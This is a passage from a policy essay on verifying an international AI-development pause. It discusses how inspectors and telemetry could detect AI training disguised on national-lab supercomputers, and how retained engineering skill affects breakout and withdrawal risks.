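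The 97% also applies to programs that were not disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four ways of disguising training as the running of a finished model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that the GPU already produces. Its training set includes 59 disguised training programs but only 19 non-AI programs, a small sample of what a national laboratory runs. More detailed readings can be impractical. The same paper describes a method that identifies AI models with 87–93% accuracy but adds at least 1,200% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take at least 13 hours.

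Measuring a whole building's power use would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in a site's total power draw. Its data come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and its detector has to distinguish training from AI systems answering requests. Scientific simulations would be harder to tell apart from training, because many of them also alternate between computing and communicating at regular intervals. However, researchers have been identifying supercomputer programs by their power use for years, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites several such studies.

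Network traffic might distinguish AI training from scientific simulation better than power use does, because training sends much larger messages than most simulations do. This is an inference from how the programs work. Fluid-flow codes would be much easier to recognise this way than codes that send large amounts of data over long distances.

Numerical precision is a weaker sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, suggests that lower-precision numbers may be more common in AI than in other work. But developers use them both to train models and to run finished ones, so precision would not reliably distinguish the two.

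Human inspectors may do better than any of these instruments, because they can read a program's code and ask its author what it does instead of guessing from the power meter. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to code, job logs and internal messages. They argue that the companies would lose little, because foreign governments can already steal most of their secrets. That argument wouldn't persuade a weapons laboratory, but it would work for Frontier.

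Inspectors would still have to use their judgement at scientific centres, because these centres train AI models too. The logs would have to show how much computation went into each model, including any further training of an earlier model. Centres don't need that total to allocate node-hours, so they would probably have to start recording it.

### A shorter path to breaking out, or a hedge?

People who support a pause disagree about whether they want this skill to survive. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because they doubt that anyone could ensure control of superhuman AI within a few years. They worry about breakout, in which a country abandons the agreement and builds such a system before others can stop it. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them. They accept the extra risk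 of keeping the chips so that people can keep using existing AI systems.

On this view, a laboratory that practises running 40,000 accelerators every day shortens the time to breakout. The restart estimates lend this some support, because after a long pause most of a prepared company's delay would come from the hardware, which scientific staff know best. The counterargument is that an exascale machine is small by current standards, and the skill would save less time if inspectors controlled the large clusters.

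Choussat and Khoja want a slowdown that would give society time to adapt. They report that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for international work on ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. Supporters of a slowdown expect development to continue, so they have reason to want competent people in charge when it speeds up. If engineers had forgotten how to find silently failing chips, the restart would be slower and more expensive, and it is hard to see how that would make it safer.

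A country that has not signed the agreement might also acquire enough chips and begin building a site for training, a case Finke (2026) considers in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke recommends letting the signatories withdraw on four months' notice so that they have time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took roughly that long, but four months allows only for construction. Restarting after a five-year pause might take 7 to 20 months, or 3 to 10 for a prepared company. If the outsider had experienced engineers and the signatories did not, withdrawal would come too late to help. A working reserve of skill would make Finke's notice period much more realistic.

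The same preparation could undermine the agreement from inside. Finke warns that developers will use a pause to prepare for a burst of training if it has a fixed end date and they are confident that nobody will renew it. The agreement might then need further limits, which would be harder to enforce. Scientific centres would be a convenient place to prepare, because testing networks and recovery software on a large machine would look like normal operations, and most of that testing would be normal operations.

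Under Finke's proposal, the pause would last five years, during which a new international body would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. Finke expects the cap to rise in steps, which would suit scientific machines well. If the first step were 10²⁵ FLOP, El Capitan could complete a run of that size in about 13 days. Companies could use machines of that class to rebuild their skill in training models, with inspectors present, before anyone restarted a site like Colossus 2.

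Whether the reserve would help or harm an agreement depends on who seems most likely to undermine it. If the main danger is one of the large signatories, every exascale machine in the United States and China adds to it, and an agreement should keep former AI engineers away from those machines. If the main danger is a country outside the agreement, the same machines and people would help the signatories defend against it. Reserves on both sides might also reassure each government that the other had little to gain by leaving, but only if each trusted its estimate of the other's reserve. LineShine stayed unannounced until it topped the world ranking, which suggests that supercomputers would have to be registered before governments could rely on such estimates.

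The exit rules would matter as much as the cap. Under the MIRI draft, a country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove its covered clusters from its territory or destroy them. Read literally, this includes every supercomputer, so the United States would have to give up Frontier and El Capitan, and China would have to give up LineShine. This would do more than any limit on low-precision arithmetic to keep the machines from giving a withdrawing country a head start, but a nuclear power is unlikely to sign an agreement that puts its weapons simulations at risk. A version that both governments could accept would probably exempt the weapons machines, and the United States could then withdraw and keep El Capitan, which could reach the cap in 31 hours.
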